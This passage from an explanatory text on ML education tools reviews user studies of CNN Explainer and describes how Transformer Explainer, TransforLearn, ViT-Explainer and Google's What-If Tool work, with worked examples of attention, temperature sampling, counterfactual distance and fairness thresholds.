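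Every average rating was above 6 on a scale from 1 to 7, except the one for "easy to understand". The animations received the highest rating. Nine of the 16 participants said they liked how the tool moved between the overview and the mathematics, the feature the designers had cared about most. The elastic view confused one student at first, but after reading the note beside it, the student correctly explained that the network runs the convolution on each input and adds up the results.

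Students' comments on the animations were more mixed than the rating. The sliding filter caught many students' attention, but they didn't report understanding convolution until they had read the text or opened the formula. One complained that convolution was "not easy to understand" from animation alone. Wang and colleagues suspect that an animation mainly helps people confirm an idea they have just formed, but note that only a controlled experiment could test this.

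Students also used their own pictures to test predictions. One expected a red bell pepper to produce high values in the red channel, and found that it did. Another searched the web for difficult cases and uploaded a picture of a pizza topped with bell peppers. The network gave bell pepper 0.71 and ladybug 0.2, and he concluded that it was "not robust", perhaps because of a red dot. A third uploaded a photograph of himself, which the network classified as an espresso, and he began tracing the activation maps backwards to find out why. The network had to give a wrong answer because softmax divides the score among ten classes, and none of them is "person".

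The students who knew least had the most trouble getting started. One said there was too much information and he hadn't known where to click, so he asked for a step-by-step tutorial. Others could follow every calculation but not the reasons for it. One of them said, "I know how to compute them, but I don't know why we compute them." These students asked why a CNN needs ReLU, why throwing away three-quarters of the numbers should improve a model, and why pooling takes the largest value and not the smallest.

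The answers to some of these questions appear only in CNN Explainer's article. A large value means that a filter found a good match, and max-pooling keeps that value while discarding its exact position. Keeping the smallest value in each block would often just keep a zero produced by ReLU. Wang and colleagues suggest letting learners replace ReLU with a linear function and watch how the predictions change, so that they could test one of these explanations themselves.

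### Why the ratings can't settle whether it teaches better

The study offers decent evidence that students enjoyed the tool and could navigate it, and some of their remarks are convincing signs of learning. But it didn't test them before and after they used the tool. Like the GAN Lab studies, it also had no comparison group, so it can't show that they learned more than they would have from a textbook. The students had also heard a short lecture on CNNs and could question a researcher throughout, either of which might explain some of what they learned.

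*CNN 101* describes a plan to assign undergraduates at random to the tool or to conventional materials such as textbooks and lecture videos, and to quiz both groups before and after. The comparison group was needed because almost any reasonable lesson should raise the scores of people who know little about a subject. Random assignment matters because students who choose an interactive page may already be keener or better prepared than those who choose a book. The paper on the finished tool reports the observational study instead and leaves quantitative tests to future work.

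The result would also depend heavily on the quiz questions. Questions about the size of a layer's output would favour people who had used CNN Explainer, which lets them see those sizes and experiment with them, while questions about why CNNs use pooling might favour people who had read the textbook.

A small comparison from outside the team was less flattering. For *An Interactive 3D Visualization Tool to Analyze the Functionality of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Fatemi Pour (2022) asked eight people, two of whom knew nothing about neural networks, to try CNN Explainer and two versions of a new 3D tool. Judging by the percentages, seven answered the rating questions about CNN Explainer. Four disagreed that it was visually clear, and three strongly agreed. Four strongly agreed that users need prior knowledge of neural networks, and three disagreed. Half of the participants said CNN Explainer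 had helped them picture the network's architecture, a larger share than for either version of the new tool. Only one in eight said it had helped them understand which parts of an image mattered to the network, compared with three-quarters for the main version of the 3D tool, which lets users cover up parts of the image.

Eight people are too few to rank the tools, and Fatemi Pour had designed one of the competing tools. The test pictures also put CNN Explainer at a disadvantage. One showed a cat, which isn't one of the ten classes Tiny VGG can recognise, while the 3D tool used a large network trained on 1,000 classes. Still, a screen with a hundred maps suits some people much better than others. The participants split sharply over clarity, which fits what Wang and colleagues saw among their own beginners.

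According to Georgia Tech's *Why is This New Deep Learning Visualization Going Viral?*, CNN Explainer attracted an average of 300 visitors a day in the six months after its release in May 2020, and instructors at Georgia Tech, the University of Wisconsin–Madison and the University of Tokyo used it in their courses. The tool may work better in a course than for a beginner working alone, because a lecturer can supply the reasons missing from the screen.

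### What a fixed network leaves out

Visitors can change the picture but not the network. Unlike in TensorFlow Playground, they can't add a layer or remove a filter to see how the predictions change. The widget for stride and padding has no effect on Tiny VGG. The ten classes also limit what people can learn from their own photographs, most of which won't show anything from those classes.

CNN Explainer doesn't show training, including backpropagation, so the learner sees a filter's weights but not how the network got them. Students in the survey and the observational study wanted to learn about training, and Wang and colleagues hoped to add it later. Someone who already knows gradient descent can fill the gap, but a complete novice may think that people chose the weights when they designed the network.

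The overview also depends on the network being tiny. Ten maps in a column fit comfortably on a laptop screen, but the last convolutional layers of VGG16, a full-sized version of the network that Tiny VGG imitates, have 512 maps each, too many for an overview. Fatemi Pour grouped similar maps and displayed one representative picture for each group, which saves space but hides the individual calculations that CNN Explainer was built to show.

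Wang and colleagues expected that letting users move between overview and formula would also work for other kinds of network, including the transformers behind language models. Transformer Explainer later used the same approach for one such transformer.

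## Following text through a language model: Transformer Explainer and similar tools

CNN Explainer can show most of an image network's inner workings as pictures. An early activation map of a coffee cup usually still resembles the cup, so a learner can compare it with the photograph and guess what the filter detects. The transformers behind language models compute with long lists of numbers that don't look like anything. Transformer Explainer, which a team led from Georgia Tech released in 2024, lets learners type their own text and follow it through GPT-2, an OpenAI transformer from 2019.

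In *Transformer Explainer*, Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026) explain why they couldn't simply reuse a design made for images. The page uses the smallest version of GPT-2, which represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as a vector, or list, of 768 numbers. A CNN diagram can show a small picture in every box, but these vectors can't be drawn as meaningful pictures. GPT-2 also repeats the same block of operations 12 times, so a full overview would be mostly repetition. Within each block, a mechanism called attention connects every token to all the earlier ones, whereas a CNN's filter covers only a small patch at a time. Each pass through the network produces only one new token, which the program draws at random from a list of probabilities and appends to the text before running the network again.

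Gao, Shao and colleagues had run into the same difficulty with an earlier tool, TransforLearn. Their paper points out that CNN Explainer's activation maps show both what the network computes and what it might mean. For a transformer, they chose to display the raw numbers so that beginners could follow the operations, and accepted that this would show less about how particular words led to a particular result.

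### From words to vectors

A transformer starts by splitting the text into tokens. Cho and colleagues give the example "Data visualization empowers", which becomes four tokens because "empowers" splits into "em" and "powers". Each token has an ID number, which the model uses to look up a vector called the token's embedding. The model learns the values in these vectors during training, along with all its other weights.

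A token's embedding is the same wherever the token occurs, so the model adds a second vector that depends only on position. One student who tried TransforLearn checked this by typing "Why do you think you are right?" The two instances of "you" had identical vectors at first and different ones after the tool added the position vectors.

The vectors then pass through the blocks one after another. Each block has two main parts, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Both use a residual connection, which adds their output to a token's vector instead of replacing it. Each token therefore keeps its own vector throughout the network, and the blocks gradually modify it.

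### Queries, keys and values

Attention is how a token's vector picks up information from earlier tokens. A block contains several attention heads that work in parallel, 12 in this version of GPT-2. Each head multiplies every token's vector by three different grids of weights, which gives three shorter vectors, the query, the key and the value. The head compares a token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, then mixes their values in proportion to how well the keys match. For the whole text at once, the formula is

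softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V,

where the rows of Q, K and V are the tokens' queries, keys and values, and d is the number of entries in each key.

Suppose a head whose vectors have only four entries processes the text "The cat sat", and its query for "sat" is (1, 2, 0, 1). To compare the query with a key, the head multiplies matching entries and adds the results, which is the same weighted sum as in a single neuron. If the key for "cat" is (0, 2, 1, 1), this gives (1 × 0) + (2 × 2) + (0 × 1) + (1 × 1) = 5.

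| Token | Key | Query × key | Divided by √4 | Attention score | First entry of value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | (1, 0, 3, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 1 |
| cat | (0, 2, 1, 1) | 5 | 2.5 | 0.74 | 3 |
| sat | (2, 0, 1, 0) | 2 | 1.0 | 0.16 | −2 |

The division stops the products from growing with the number of entries in the vectors, and softmax turns the results into attention scores. The first entry of the head's output for "sat" is (0.10 × 1) + (0.74 × 3) + (0.16 × −2), or about 2.0, most of which comes from "cat". All the numbers are invented, but GPT-2 does the same calculation with 64 entries per head.

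The head does this for every token at once, with a mask that excludes later tokens. For "cat", the program sets the product of its query and the key for "sat" to minus infinity, which softmax turns into a score of zero. Without the mask, the model could have used the token it was being trained to predict.

The block joins the outputs of its 12 heads into one vector of 768 numbers, multiplies it by another grid of weights and adds the result to the token's vector. The MLP, which has two layers of ordinary neurons, then expands each token's vector from 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a curve similar to ReLU and shrinks the result back to 768. It processes each token separately, so information passes between tokens only in the attention heads.

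### Choosing the next token

After the last block, the model multiplies the final token's vector by one more grid of weights. This produces a logit for each of the 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary. Softmax would turn the logits straight into probabilities, but most programs first divide them by a number called the temperature, T:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / (exp(z₁ / T) + exp(z₂ / T) + …).

Suppose the text is "The cat sat on the" and the vocabulary has only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0, as in the earlier softmax example.

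| Next token | Logit | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 2 | 86.7% | 66.5% | 50.6% |
| sofa | 1 | 11.7% | 24.5% | 30.7% |
| moon | 0 | 1.6% | 9.0% | 18.6% |

At a temperature of 0.5, the program would choose "mat" about 55 times as often as "moon", and at a temperature of 2, less than three times as often. The ranking of the tokens stays the same. Temperature, often called a "creativity" control, only changes how evenly the probability is spread over options that the model has already scored.

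Two other settings remove unlikely tokens. Top-k keeps the k most likely ones. With k = 2 and a temperature of 1, "moon" is removed, and "mat" and "sofa" rise to 73% and 27%. Top-p keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose combined probability exceeds p. If p is 0.6 and the temperature is 1, "mat" alone is enough, so the program always chooses it. At a temperature of 2, the probability of "mat" is below 0.6, so top-p also keeps "sofa", and the program chooses between them with probabilities of 62% and 38%. Changing the temperature can therefore change how many tokens top-p keeps, but not how many top-k keeps.

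### How Transformer Explainer presents all this

The page draws the text as coloured bands running from left to right, modelled on a Sankey diagram, where the width of a band shows how much is flowing. Here the width is proportional to the number of entries in a token's vector. The bands start out grey, split into queries, keys and values, widen in the MLP and narrow again, and end at a ranked list of possible next tokens. Queries are blue and keys are red, so the attention scores they produce are purple.

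Cho and colleagues wanted learners to follow the tokens visually. Earlier diagrams mostly drew components as boxes joined by plain lines, which shows the order of the operations but not what happens to any one word. To make room for the bands, the page shows only one block and one of the model's 144 heads at a time. Other heads appear as a stack of cards behind the current one, and other blocks appear as bands that fade out beyond the current block. When the learner moves to another block, an animation folds up the old one and unfolds the new one.

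Clicking a component with a magnifying-glass icon expands it in place while its surroundings fade, much like CNN Explainer's elastic views. The attention view animates the calculation in the table above (query-key products, scaling, masking and softmax), and the learner can hover over any cell to read its value. The probability view starts with the logits, divides them by the temperature, removes the tokens excluded by top-k or top-p and applies softmax. Hovering over a token there opens a card showing the equations with that token's numbers filled in.

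Most of the model's multiplications are far too large to show in full. The grid that produces one block's queries has almost 590,000 weights, so the page draws it as a condensed heat map, which Cho and colleagues describe as a symbol of the calculation. Learners using Transformer Explainer can check the attention scores and the final probabilities but not most of the calculations in between, whereas CNN Explainer lets them check the arithmetic behind any pixel of an activation map.

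Learners can replace the example text with their own and press a button to generate the next token. The model runs in the browser, so the bands and the probabilities update within moments. The page appends the chosen token to the text, and pressing the button again shows how an unlikely early choice affects the tokens that follow. Sliders for temperature, top-k and top-p sit next to the button.

A text card in the corner offers a guided tour of about 20 steps, starting with the idea that the model produces one token at a time. Each step highlights the relevant part of the diagram in yellow, and a pointing finger marks what to click. Learners can close the card, jump to any step from a menu, or click a component to open its explanation.

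### Three rounds of changes

The first version had far fewer settings. *Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes a page with the flow diagram, expandable attention and a temperature slider, but no top-k or top-p. Its example is a professor with more than 300 students, some of whom regard language models as "magic". The model would run in each student's browser, so nobody would have to install anything.

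That version showed just the first head of the first block and only hinted at the rest. Three instructors who had taught machine learning said that the idea of many heads and blocks stayed abstract when students couldn't visit them and compare their attention patterns. They also wanted more detail on how the model calculates the probabilities. In the second phase, the team let learners move between heads and blocks, and added the step-by-step probability view and the other two sampling settings.

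The new version did well in a usability study with 145 people, most of whom preferred it to a blog post. Some participants didn't know what to look at first, so the third phase added the guided tour. In a later study with 90 people, users rated the tour the most helpful feature. The developers of GAN Lab and CNN Explainer had run into the same problem, which suggests that free exploration doesn't help people much when they don't yet know what is worth trying.

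The instructors' feedback deserves less weight than the users', since two of the three instructors co-authored the paper. On the instructors' advice, the team reduced layer normalisation (a step that rescales each vector) and residual connections to dots and lines with short explanations. The MLP has no interactive view like those for attention and probabilities, and Cho and colleagues now list this as something to fix.

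Georgia Tech (2026) reports that more than 563,000 people had used Transformer Explainer by 31 March 2026, including 150,000 in the first three months. That is several times GAN Lab's last published total. The figure doesn't measure how many of them stayed long enough to learn anything.

### Showing every operation, or one component at a time

LLM Visualization, by the software engineer Brendan Bycroft, draws a whole transformer as a three-dimensional structure of blocks and animates its calculation, in Bycroft's words, "down to every add & multiply". This is possible because the model is tiny. As Hackaday's *An Animated Walkthrough Of How Large Language Models Work* (2024) explains, it has only about 85,000 weights and puts six letters into alphabetical order. The model's vocabulary consists of the letters A, B and C, and the walkthrough always uses the input C B A B B C.

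Cho and colleagues reasonably object that learners can't enter their own text and that so much mathematics at once may overwhelm a beginner. But the sorting task has a right answer, an advantage they don't mention. A learner knows the output should be A B B B C C and can check each step against that, whereas nobody can say exactly what should follow "The cat sat on the". For a programmer who wants to build a transformer, seeing every grid at its relative size is probably worth the extra effort.

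Microgpt, a newer page, also uses a tiny model. Visitors can train it themselves, whereas Transformer Explainer and CNN Explainer show only models that are already trained. By default, Microgpt's model has 4,000 weights and learns to invent names, and visitors can click on its activations for explanations. Its maker described the page in a *Show HN* post on the forum Hacker News in early 2026.

TransforLearn, from 2023, explains transformers through the task of translating English into Chinese. Before building it, Gao and colleagues interviewed two university lecturers and surveyed 25 students who had already studied transformers. Both lecturers taught the subject by breaking the model into a sequence of slides, and one thought that slides oversimplified a structure with so many layers. Many of the students said they understood the theory but were lost when they tried to use it in their own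 projects, so the team built the tool around a practical task.

This requires the original form of the transformer, which has two halves. The encoder processes the whole English sentence at once, and the decoder then writes the Chinese sentence one token at a time. Some of the decoder's attention heads draw on its own output so far, and others draw on the encoder's output. GPT-2 has only the decoder half, so Transformer Explainer can't show how the halves interact, which was one of the things the surveyed students had found hard.

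Learners can explore TransforLearn in two ways. They can start from a flowchart and open a separate view for each component, where clicking a cell shows the formula and numbers behind it. Or they can step through the translation. For "Why are you so happy?", a learner might move from the step that produces 为什么 ("why") to the one that produces 如此 ("so") and watch the decoder's input grow.

Cho and colleagues argue that the separate views make it hard to follow data from one component to the next, and that the tool needs a server and isn't available online. They were promoting a competitor, but their first point is fair, because someone who opens five views has to remember how they connect.

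One student used TransforLearn to look at the attention heads for the sentence "I have an idea". He noticed that several heads in the last encoder block had strong colours around "have an idea" and concluded that each head has its own focus. This is a sensible guess, but the colours can't confirm it, because attention scores show how heavily a head weighted each token, not whether different weights would have changed the translation.

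### Bringing the pictures back

Transformers can also classify images. *ViT-Explainer* (Hernandez, Fernández-Espinosa and colleagues, 2026) explains the vision transformer, which cuts a photograph into square patches and treats each patch as a token. The tool uses a picture of 96 by 96 pixels, divided into a three-by-three grid of patches. Each patch holds 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, which the model converts into a vector of 1,024. The model also adds one token that belongs to no patch and gathers information for the final classification.

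With ten tokens, each head has a ten-by-ten table of attention scores, small enough to display in full. A more common grid of 14 by 14 patches would give 197 tokens and 38,809 scores per head. The page also lays the scores over the photograph, so learners can hover over a patch to see which other parts of the picture it attends to. This brings back some of CNN Explainer's readability. Another view uses the logit lens, a research method, to show how the scores for each class change from layer to layer.

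The coarse grid makes the model less accurate. It may recognise a dog but get the breed wrong, and Hernandez and colleagues warn that attention may behave differently with finer grids. Learners therefore get a complete view of a slightly unusual model. GAN Lab's use of points on a plane instead of images involves a similar trade-off.

Six computer science students tried the tool, first in a guided tour and then with their own photographs. They gave it an average score of 90.4 on the System Usability Scale, a ten-question survey scored from 0 to 100, on which 68 is the usual benchmark. Five named the attention patterns between patches as helpful, while one complained of not knowing which parts of the page were clickable. Five of the six already had coursework or professional experience in the area, so the high score is weak evidence of how usable beginners would find the tool.

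### What GPT-2 can teach about current assistants

Most people who open Transformer Explainer probably want to understand the chatbot they use, and GPT-2 is a poor stand-in for one. OpenAI trained it only to continue text from web pages. If a learner types a question, GPT-2 may well continue with another question, because it lacks the instruction tuning that teaches an assistant to answer. It also can't search the web or run code, and it accepts at most 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 English words.

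Cho and colleagues reply that they chose GPT-2 because people have heard of it, it runs fast, and its architecture resembles that of GPT-4 and later models. This is largely convincing for the mechanics. IBM describes a larger OpenAI model with 12,288 numbers per token, whose weights repeat a pattern of six grids. Four are square, and the other two are four times as long in one direction. Each GPT-2 block has the same six grids: three for queries, keys and values, one that combines the heads, and two in the MLP. The larger model's vectors are 16 times as long, so each of its grids has 256 times as many weights, but a learner who understood one set would recognise the other.

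More recent models are harder to compare with the one in Transformer Explainer. OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's architecture, and many newer open models encode position differently or send each token through only a few of many MLPs. A learner who knows the design that Transformer Explainer teaches could pick up these variations quickly.

Georgia Tech quotes Aeree Cho, one of the tool's lead developers, as saying that people who know a language model predicts probabilities for the next token are less likely to take its outputs "as absolute". That seems right, since a likely continuation can easily be false. But it would be a bad mistake to conclude that a program which "only" predicts the next token can't do anything difficult, as some learners may after seeing GPT-2's clumsy sentences. Producing text one token at a time constrains the form of the output, but learners can infer very little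 from it about how much useful computation goes into each token. Current assistants also produce long stretches of reasoning before they answer, and they act on what their tools return, neither of which a learner can see in a single step of GPT-2.

Another of the developers, Alex Karpekov, hopes that understanding the technology will stop people from seeing these systems as human-like or sentient. The tool can correct some misunderstandings, such as the idea that temperature adds creativity. Even so, one participant in the 90-person study still wrote about adjusting "how much creativity I want it to have". The tool can't settle whether a system could be sentient, because its diagram of the arithmetic shows that the text comes from computation, and people who disagree about machine sentience mostly agree on that already.

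Participants in the same study asked for larger models such as GPT-4 and for longer texts. Cho and colleagues would like to provide both, but large models are hard to run in a browser, and long texts would quickly crowd the screen. A head computes 55 attention scores for ten tokens and 500,500 for 1,000 tokens, and some current assistants accept hundreds of thousands of tokens.

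## Questioning a trained model from outside: the What-If Tool

Google released the What-If Tool in September 2018. A bank employee testing a loan model can use it to change applicants' data, run the model again and compare the results. Unlike CNN Explainer and Transformer Explainer, it does not show the model's arithmetic.

### Why the model stays closed

In the launch announcement, Wexler and colleagues argued that practitioners usually had to write code specific to their model to answer a "what if" question, which took time and excluded colleagues who couldn't program. Their first prototype only let the user edit a data point and rerun the prediction. Four teams and eight individuals at Google set it up with models they were already building and used it in their daily work for two or three weeks. Over 15 months of such trials, Wexler and colleagues added ways to explore a data set and to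 measure a model's performance and fairness.

Another reason Wexler and colleagues ignored the model's internals was that some models are so complex that their internal values may mean nothing useful to a person, but anyone can raise an applicant's age and see what happens to the prediction. They still hoped to use internal information where a model made it available. A November 2019 version, announced on the official discussion list, Google Groups' *What-If Tool*, could display attributions, which are estimates of how much each input contributed to a prediction.

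The standard demonstration uses records from the 1994 US census. *A Walkthrough with UCI Census Data*, from Google's People + AI Research (PAIR) team, which built the tool, explains that each record holds 14 facts, called features, about one person, such as age, education and marital status. PAIR trained a simple linear model on about 30,000 records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and loaded 5,000 other records into the tool. The model gives each person a score from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.5 or more counts as a prediction of high income.

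### Arranging the data

Each record first appears as a dot, blue if the model predicts high income and red if it predicts low income. Dots with higher scores are higher on the screen. The user can choose any feature for either axis, for the colour, or for sorting the dots into boxes. With years of education on the horizontal axis, for example, blue dots become more common towards the right. If the data are images, thumbnails replace the dots.

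Users can arrange the dots by the correct answer along one axis and the model's prediction along the other. This produces a confusion matrix, a table that separates correct predictions from each kind of error. A printed confusion matrix gives only totals, but this one shows each example as a dot, so users can click on the dots for people the model got wrong and look for something they share.

A separate tab summarises the values of each feature. More than 3,300 of the 5,000 people are men and more than 4,200 are white, so Google PAIR warns that the model may be less accurate for everyone else. About 90% of people have no capital gains (profits from selling assets such as shares), while a few have gains of up to $100,000.

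These arrangements show which things occur together, but not which features the model uses. Scores might rise with education because the model gives weight to education, or because it gives weight to occupation and educated people have different jobs. To find out which, the user has to change one feature and keep the other fixed.

### Editing one person

Clicking a dot opens that person's record, where the user can change any value and rerun the model. In Google PAIR's example, a 42-year-old has a score of 0.472, just under the threshold. Changing the age to 48 raises the score to 0.510, and the prediction becomes high income. The panel keeps both results for comparison. Users can also duplicate a record to try several versions side by side. According to Google PAIR, an edited dot turns grey until the model produces a new prediction for it.

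The tool lets the user create a person who could not exist. The census data store education both as a category and as a number of school years, so a user can easily give someone a doctorate but leave them with nine years of schooling. Changing a woman's sex to male may leave a man still listed as a wife. The model scores these records too, but its training data included nobody like them, so the scores are little help in predicting how it will treat real people.

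Even a plausible edit can give false reassurance. Wexler and colleagues suggest asking whether a woman would have got a loan if she were a man. If changing the sex field doesn't change her score, the model doesn't use that field directly, but it may use something correlated with it. In *Playing with AI Fairness*, Weinberger gives the example of maternity leave, which can leave gaps in a woman's work history that count against her, and changing the sex field doesn't remove those gaps.

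### Finding the nearest counterfactual

The user can also ask what would have to be different for a prediction to change. The tool then shows the nearest counterfactual, which is the most similar person in the loaded data for whom the model makes a different prediction.

To measure similarity, the tool calculates a distance for each feature and adds them up. For a numeric feature, such as age, the distance between persons a and b is

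|a − b| / σ,

where σ is the feature's standard deviation, a measure of how widely its values are spread across the whole data set. Without this division, a difference of $1,000 in capital gains would count a thousand times as much as a difference of one year in age. For a feature with categories, such as occupation, the distance is 0 if the two people have the same value. If they differ, it is

p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …,

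where each p is the share of people in one category. This sum is the probability that two people drawn at random have the same value. With ten equally common occupations, it is 10 × 0.1² = 0.1.

Suppose the model predicts a low income for the selected person and a high income for two similar people in the data. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Feature | Selected person | Candidate A | Candidate B | σ, or distance if different | Distance to A | Distance to B |
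|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 42 | 48 | 42 | 12 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Hours worked per week | 40 | 45 | 48 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Occupation | Sales | Sales | Clerical | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Total | | | | | 1.0 | 0.9 |

Candidate B is closer, so it is the nearest counterfactual. This way of adding up differences is called L1, and Wexler and colleagues made it the default because non-experts find it more intuitive. Some early users asked for L2, which squares the differences, adds them and takes the square root. Under L2, the distance to A is √(0.25 + 0.25) ≈ 0.71 and to B is √(0.64 + 0.01) ≈ 0.81, so A becomes the nearest. Squaring makes B's one large difference count for more than A's two moderate ones. Neither answer is more correct, so a practitioner who gets a different person from each should look at both.

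The rule for categories makes the search favour people of the same race and sex who have different jobs. In the example, a different occupation adds only 0.1 to the distance, about as much as one extra hour of work a week. In Google PAIR's sample, roughly 66% of people are men, so a difference in sex adds 0.66² + 0.34² ≈ 0.55. A difference in race adds at least 0.7, because most people in the sample are white. These weights may explain why the nearest counterfactuals in both the walkthrough and the launch announcement differ from the selected person in age and occupation. The search is also unlikely to reveal whether race matters to the model.

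For a feature with hundreds of values, such as an ID number, a difference adds almost nothing to the distance. When students at MIT used the tool to study a model of police searches, the nearest counterfactual often differed mainly in which officer was involved. The officer did affect the model's predictions, but the distance formula also made such cases easier to find. Users who run the tool in a notebook, a document that combines code with its results, can replace the formula with their own, as Google PAIR's *Find a Counterfactual* explains. According to the same page, if the model predicts a number instead of a class, the tool looks for the most similar person whose prediction differs by more than a set amount, by default the standard deviation of the model's predictions.

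The nearest counterfactual is a real record, so it avoids describing an impossible person, as an edited record can. *counterfactuals* (2023), which presents a software package that includes this method, says the method is meant to find examples that are plausible, close to the original and certain to have a different prediction. Researchers often use the method as a baseline for newer ones.

But the search can only return someone in the loaded data. The sample may lack a 43-year-old in sales who works 40 hours a week and is predicted to have a high income. The user then gets candidate B and may conclude that the selected person would need to work eight more hours a week. With a small sample, the nearest counterfactual may not resemble the selected person at all. The search also doesn't show which of the differences changed the prediction. The user can check this by copying B's hours into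 the selected person's record and rerunning the model, then doing the same with B's occupation.

Wexler and colleagues acknowledge that their use of "counterfactual" can be confusing, because in causal research the word means what would have happened to the same person under different circumstances, and candidate B is a different person. Even if working eight more hours would change the prediction, it might not change what the selected person earns.

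### Partial dependence plots

One of Wexler and colleagues' examples seems to contradict itself. They loaded 500 census records and two models, a neural network and a linear model. The network gave one person with capital gains of $3,411 a score of only 0.336. Raising the gains to $20,000 increased the score to 0.991, as one might expect. But the nearest counterfactual, the most similar person for whom the network predicted high income, had no capital gains.

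A partial dependence plot helps explain this by showing the score for a whole range of values. For a numeric feature, the tool takes ten evenly spaced values between the lowest and the highest in the data, puts each into the selected person's record while leaving everything else unchanged, and draws a line through the resulting scores. It can also do this for everyone at once. If f is the model and there are n people, the height of the global plot at value v is

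PD(v) = (1/n) × [f(person 1 with the feature set to v) + … + f(person n with the feature set to v)].

Google PAIR's *Visualize Partial Dependence Plots* shows that the network's average score falls as capital gains rise from zero to about $3,000, then climbs, while the linear model's score rises all the way. Nine people in ten have no capital gains, so the network has probably learned to treat zero as uninformative about income and small gains as a sign of low income. Google PAIR presents this explanation as a hypothesis, and the tool can't confirm it because it shows only the model's outputs.

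A user who accepted the default settings could miss the dip. If capital gains range from zero to $100,000, ten evenly spaced values are about $11,000 apart, so the plot jumps from zero to well past $3,000. Users can set a narrower range by hand, but they first have to suspect that the plot is missing something.

The global plot can also hide effects that cancel out. If a higher age raises the score by 0.2 for half the people and lowers it by 0.2 for the rest, the average is flat, and age appears not to matter. Wexler and colleagues recommend comparing the global plot with plots for individuals.

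Correlated features are harder to deal with. *Partial Dependence and Individual Conditional Expectation plots*, a page in the documentation for the machine-learning library scikit-learn, warns that both kinds of plot assume the chosen feature is independent of the others. When it isn't, they use "absurd data points". The walkthrough's age plot runs from 17 to 72, so at its left edge a married 42-year-old becomes 17 but keeps the same marriage, job and education. The plot looks as smooth where the model has seen no similar people as where it has seen many.

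Wexler and colleagues criticised an earlier tool, Prospector, for relying on features being independent, and said that their tool could analyse several correlated features together. It can do this in the dot display and the tables of errors, where users can combine two features. The partial dependence plots still change one feature at a time, so they share Prospector's weakness. Restricting the range to values realistic for the selected person helps, but leaves less of the plot to interpret.

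### Comparing two models

If the user loads two models, the display opens with one model's score on each axis. People on whom the models agree lie near the diagonal, and those far from it are worth inspecting. The person with $3,411 in capital gains was one of these, since the linear model had predicted high income from the start. The partial dependence plots show a line for each model, which revealed that the two models treat capital gains differently.

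Plotting one model's scores against another's in the What-If Tool is useful when a practitioner has retrained a model and wants to know what changed. Two models with the same overall accuracy may make their mistakes on different people. A point's distance from the diagonal shows only how much the models disagree, so the user still needs the correct answers to find out which model is right. Models that agree may also both be wrong, particularly if they learned from the same biased data.

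### Errors by group, and what each error costs

Once the user specifies which feature holds the correct answer, the tool can calculate how often the model is wrong. At a threshold of 0.5, the walkthrough's linear model is wrong about 18% of the time. About 10% of its predictions are false positives (it predicts high income for someone who doesn't have it) and about 8% are false negatives (it fails to predict high income for someone who does).

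The user can then split these results by one feature, such as sex, or by a combination of two. Wexler and colleagues considered combinations important because of an audit by Buolamwini and Gebru, which found that three commercial systems for classifying faces performed worst on women with darker skin. Separate figures for women and for people with darker skin could have hidden the size of the problem.

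The census model is more accurate for women than for men, but accuracy alone can mislead. If only 10% of women in a data set have high incomes, a model that never predicts high income for a woman is 90% accurate for women but wrong about every woman with a high income. Users therefore need to look at false positives and false negatives separately.

Accuracy figures are also less reliable for small groups. The 500 records in Wexler and colleagues' example include 161 women. If the women's racial mix matches that of the larger sample, only about 25 of them are not white, and one more wrong prediction would lower that group's accuracy by four percentage points. The tool initially lists groups by size, so users can at least easily see which figures to trust less.

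The cost ratio lets users specify how bad each kind of error is. Google PAIR's *Relationship Between Cost Ratio and Thresholds* defines it through the cost of a false positive relative to that of a false negative, and gives the example of a model that helps decide who goes into intensive care. Sending someone there unnecessarily is expensive, but failing to send someone who needs it may be fatal. With a cost ratio of r, the tool looks for the threshold that minimises

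r × (number of false positives) + (number of false negatives).

If the scores were exact probabilities, the best threshold would be r / (1 + r), where r is how bad a false positive is relative to a false negative. A patient with probability p of needing intensive care should go there when the expected loss from sending them, r × (1 − p), is lower than the expected loss from not sending them, p. If a false negative is four times as bad as a false positive, r is 0.25 and the threshold is 0.2. The threshold is 0.5 when r is 1 and about 0.67 when r is 2.

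The tool picks the threshold that works best on the loaded data instead of using this formula. In the walkthrough, that threshold is 0.4 for a ratio of 1 and 0.77 for a ratio of 2. These differ from the theoretical values because a model's scores are rarely exact probabilities and any sample varies by chance. The tool selects the threshold and measures its performance on the same records, which makes the result look slightly better than it is, so it helps to follow Google PAIR's advice and check the threshold on a larger test set if possible.

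An early version rearranged all the dots whenever the user moved a threshold slider. Users of the What-If Tool found the constant movement confusing and slow, although similar immediate feedback made TensorFlow Playground popular. Wexler and colleagues replaced the dots in this tab with confusion matrices and curves that show the trade-off between the two kinds of error. Users preferred the steadier display, perhaps because they were trying to reach a decision rather than build an intuition.

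### Five ways to set the thresholds

For a model with two possible results, the tool can set a separate threshold for each group. It offers five strategies:

| Strategy | How the tool sets the thresholds |
|---|---|
| Single threshold | One threshold for everyone, based only on the cost ratio |
| Group thresholds | The lowest-cost threshold for each group separately |
| Demographic parity | The model predicts the positive result for the same share of each group |
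| Equal opportunity | Among people whose correct answer is positive, the model finds the same share in each group |
| Equal accuracy | The model is right about the same share of each group |

Wexler and colleagues' table describes equal opportunity differently, by how many of the people predicted positive really are positive. The definition above follows the earlier research they cite. Google Research's *Attacking discrimination with smarter machine learning* explains this definition with a loan example, in which the lender should approve an equal share of every group among applicants able to repay.

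Another invented example shows how these aims conflict. A model has given each of 20 men and 20 women one of four scores.

| Score | Men | Men with high income | Women | Women with high income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 12 | 9 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.4 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Total | 20 | 12 | 20 | 4 |

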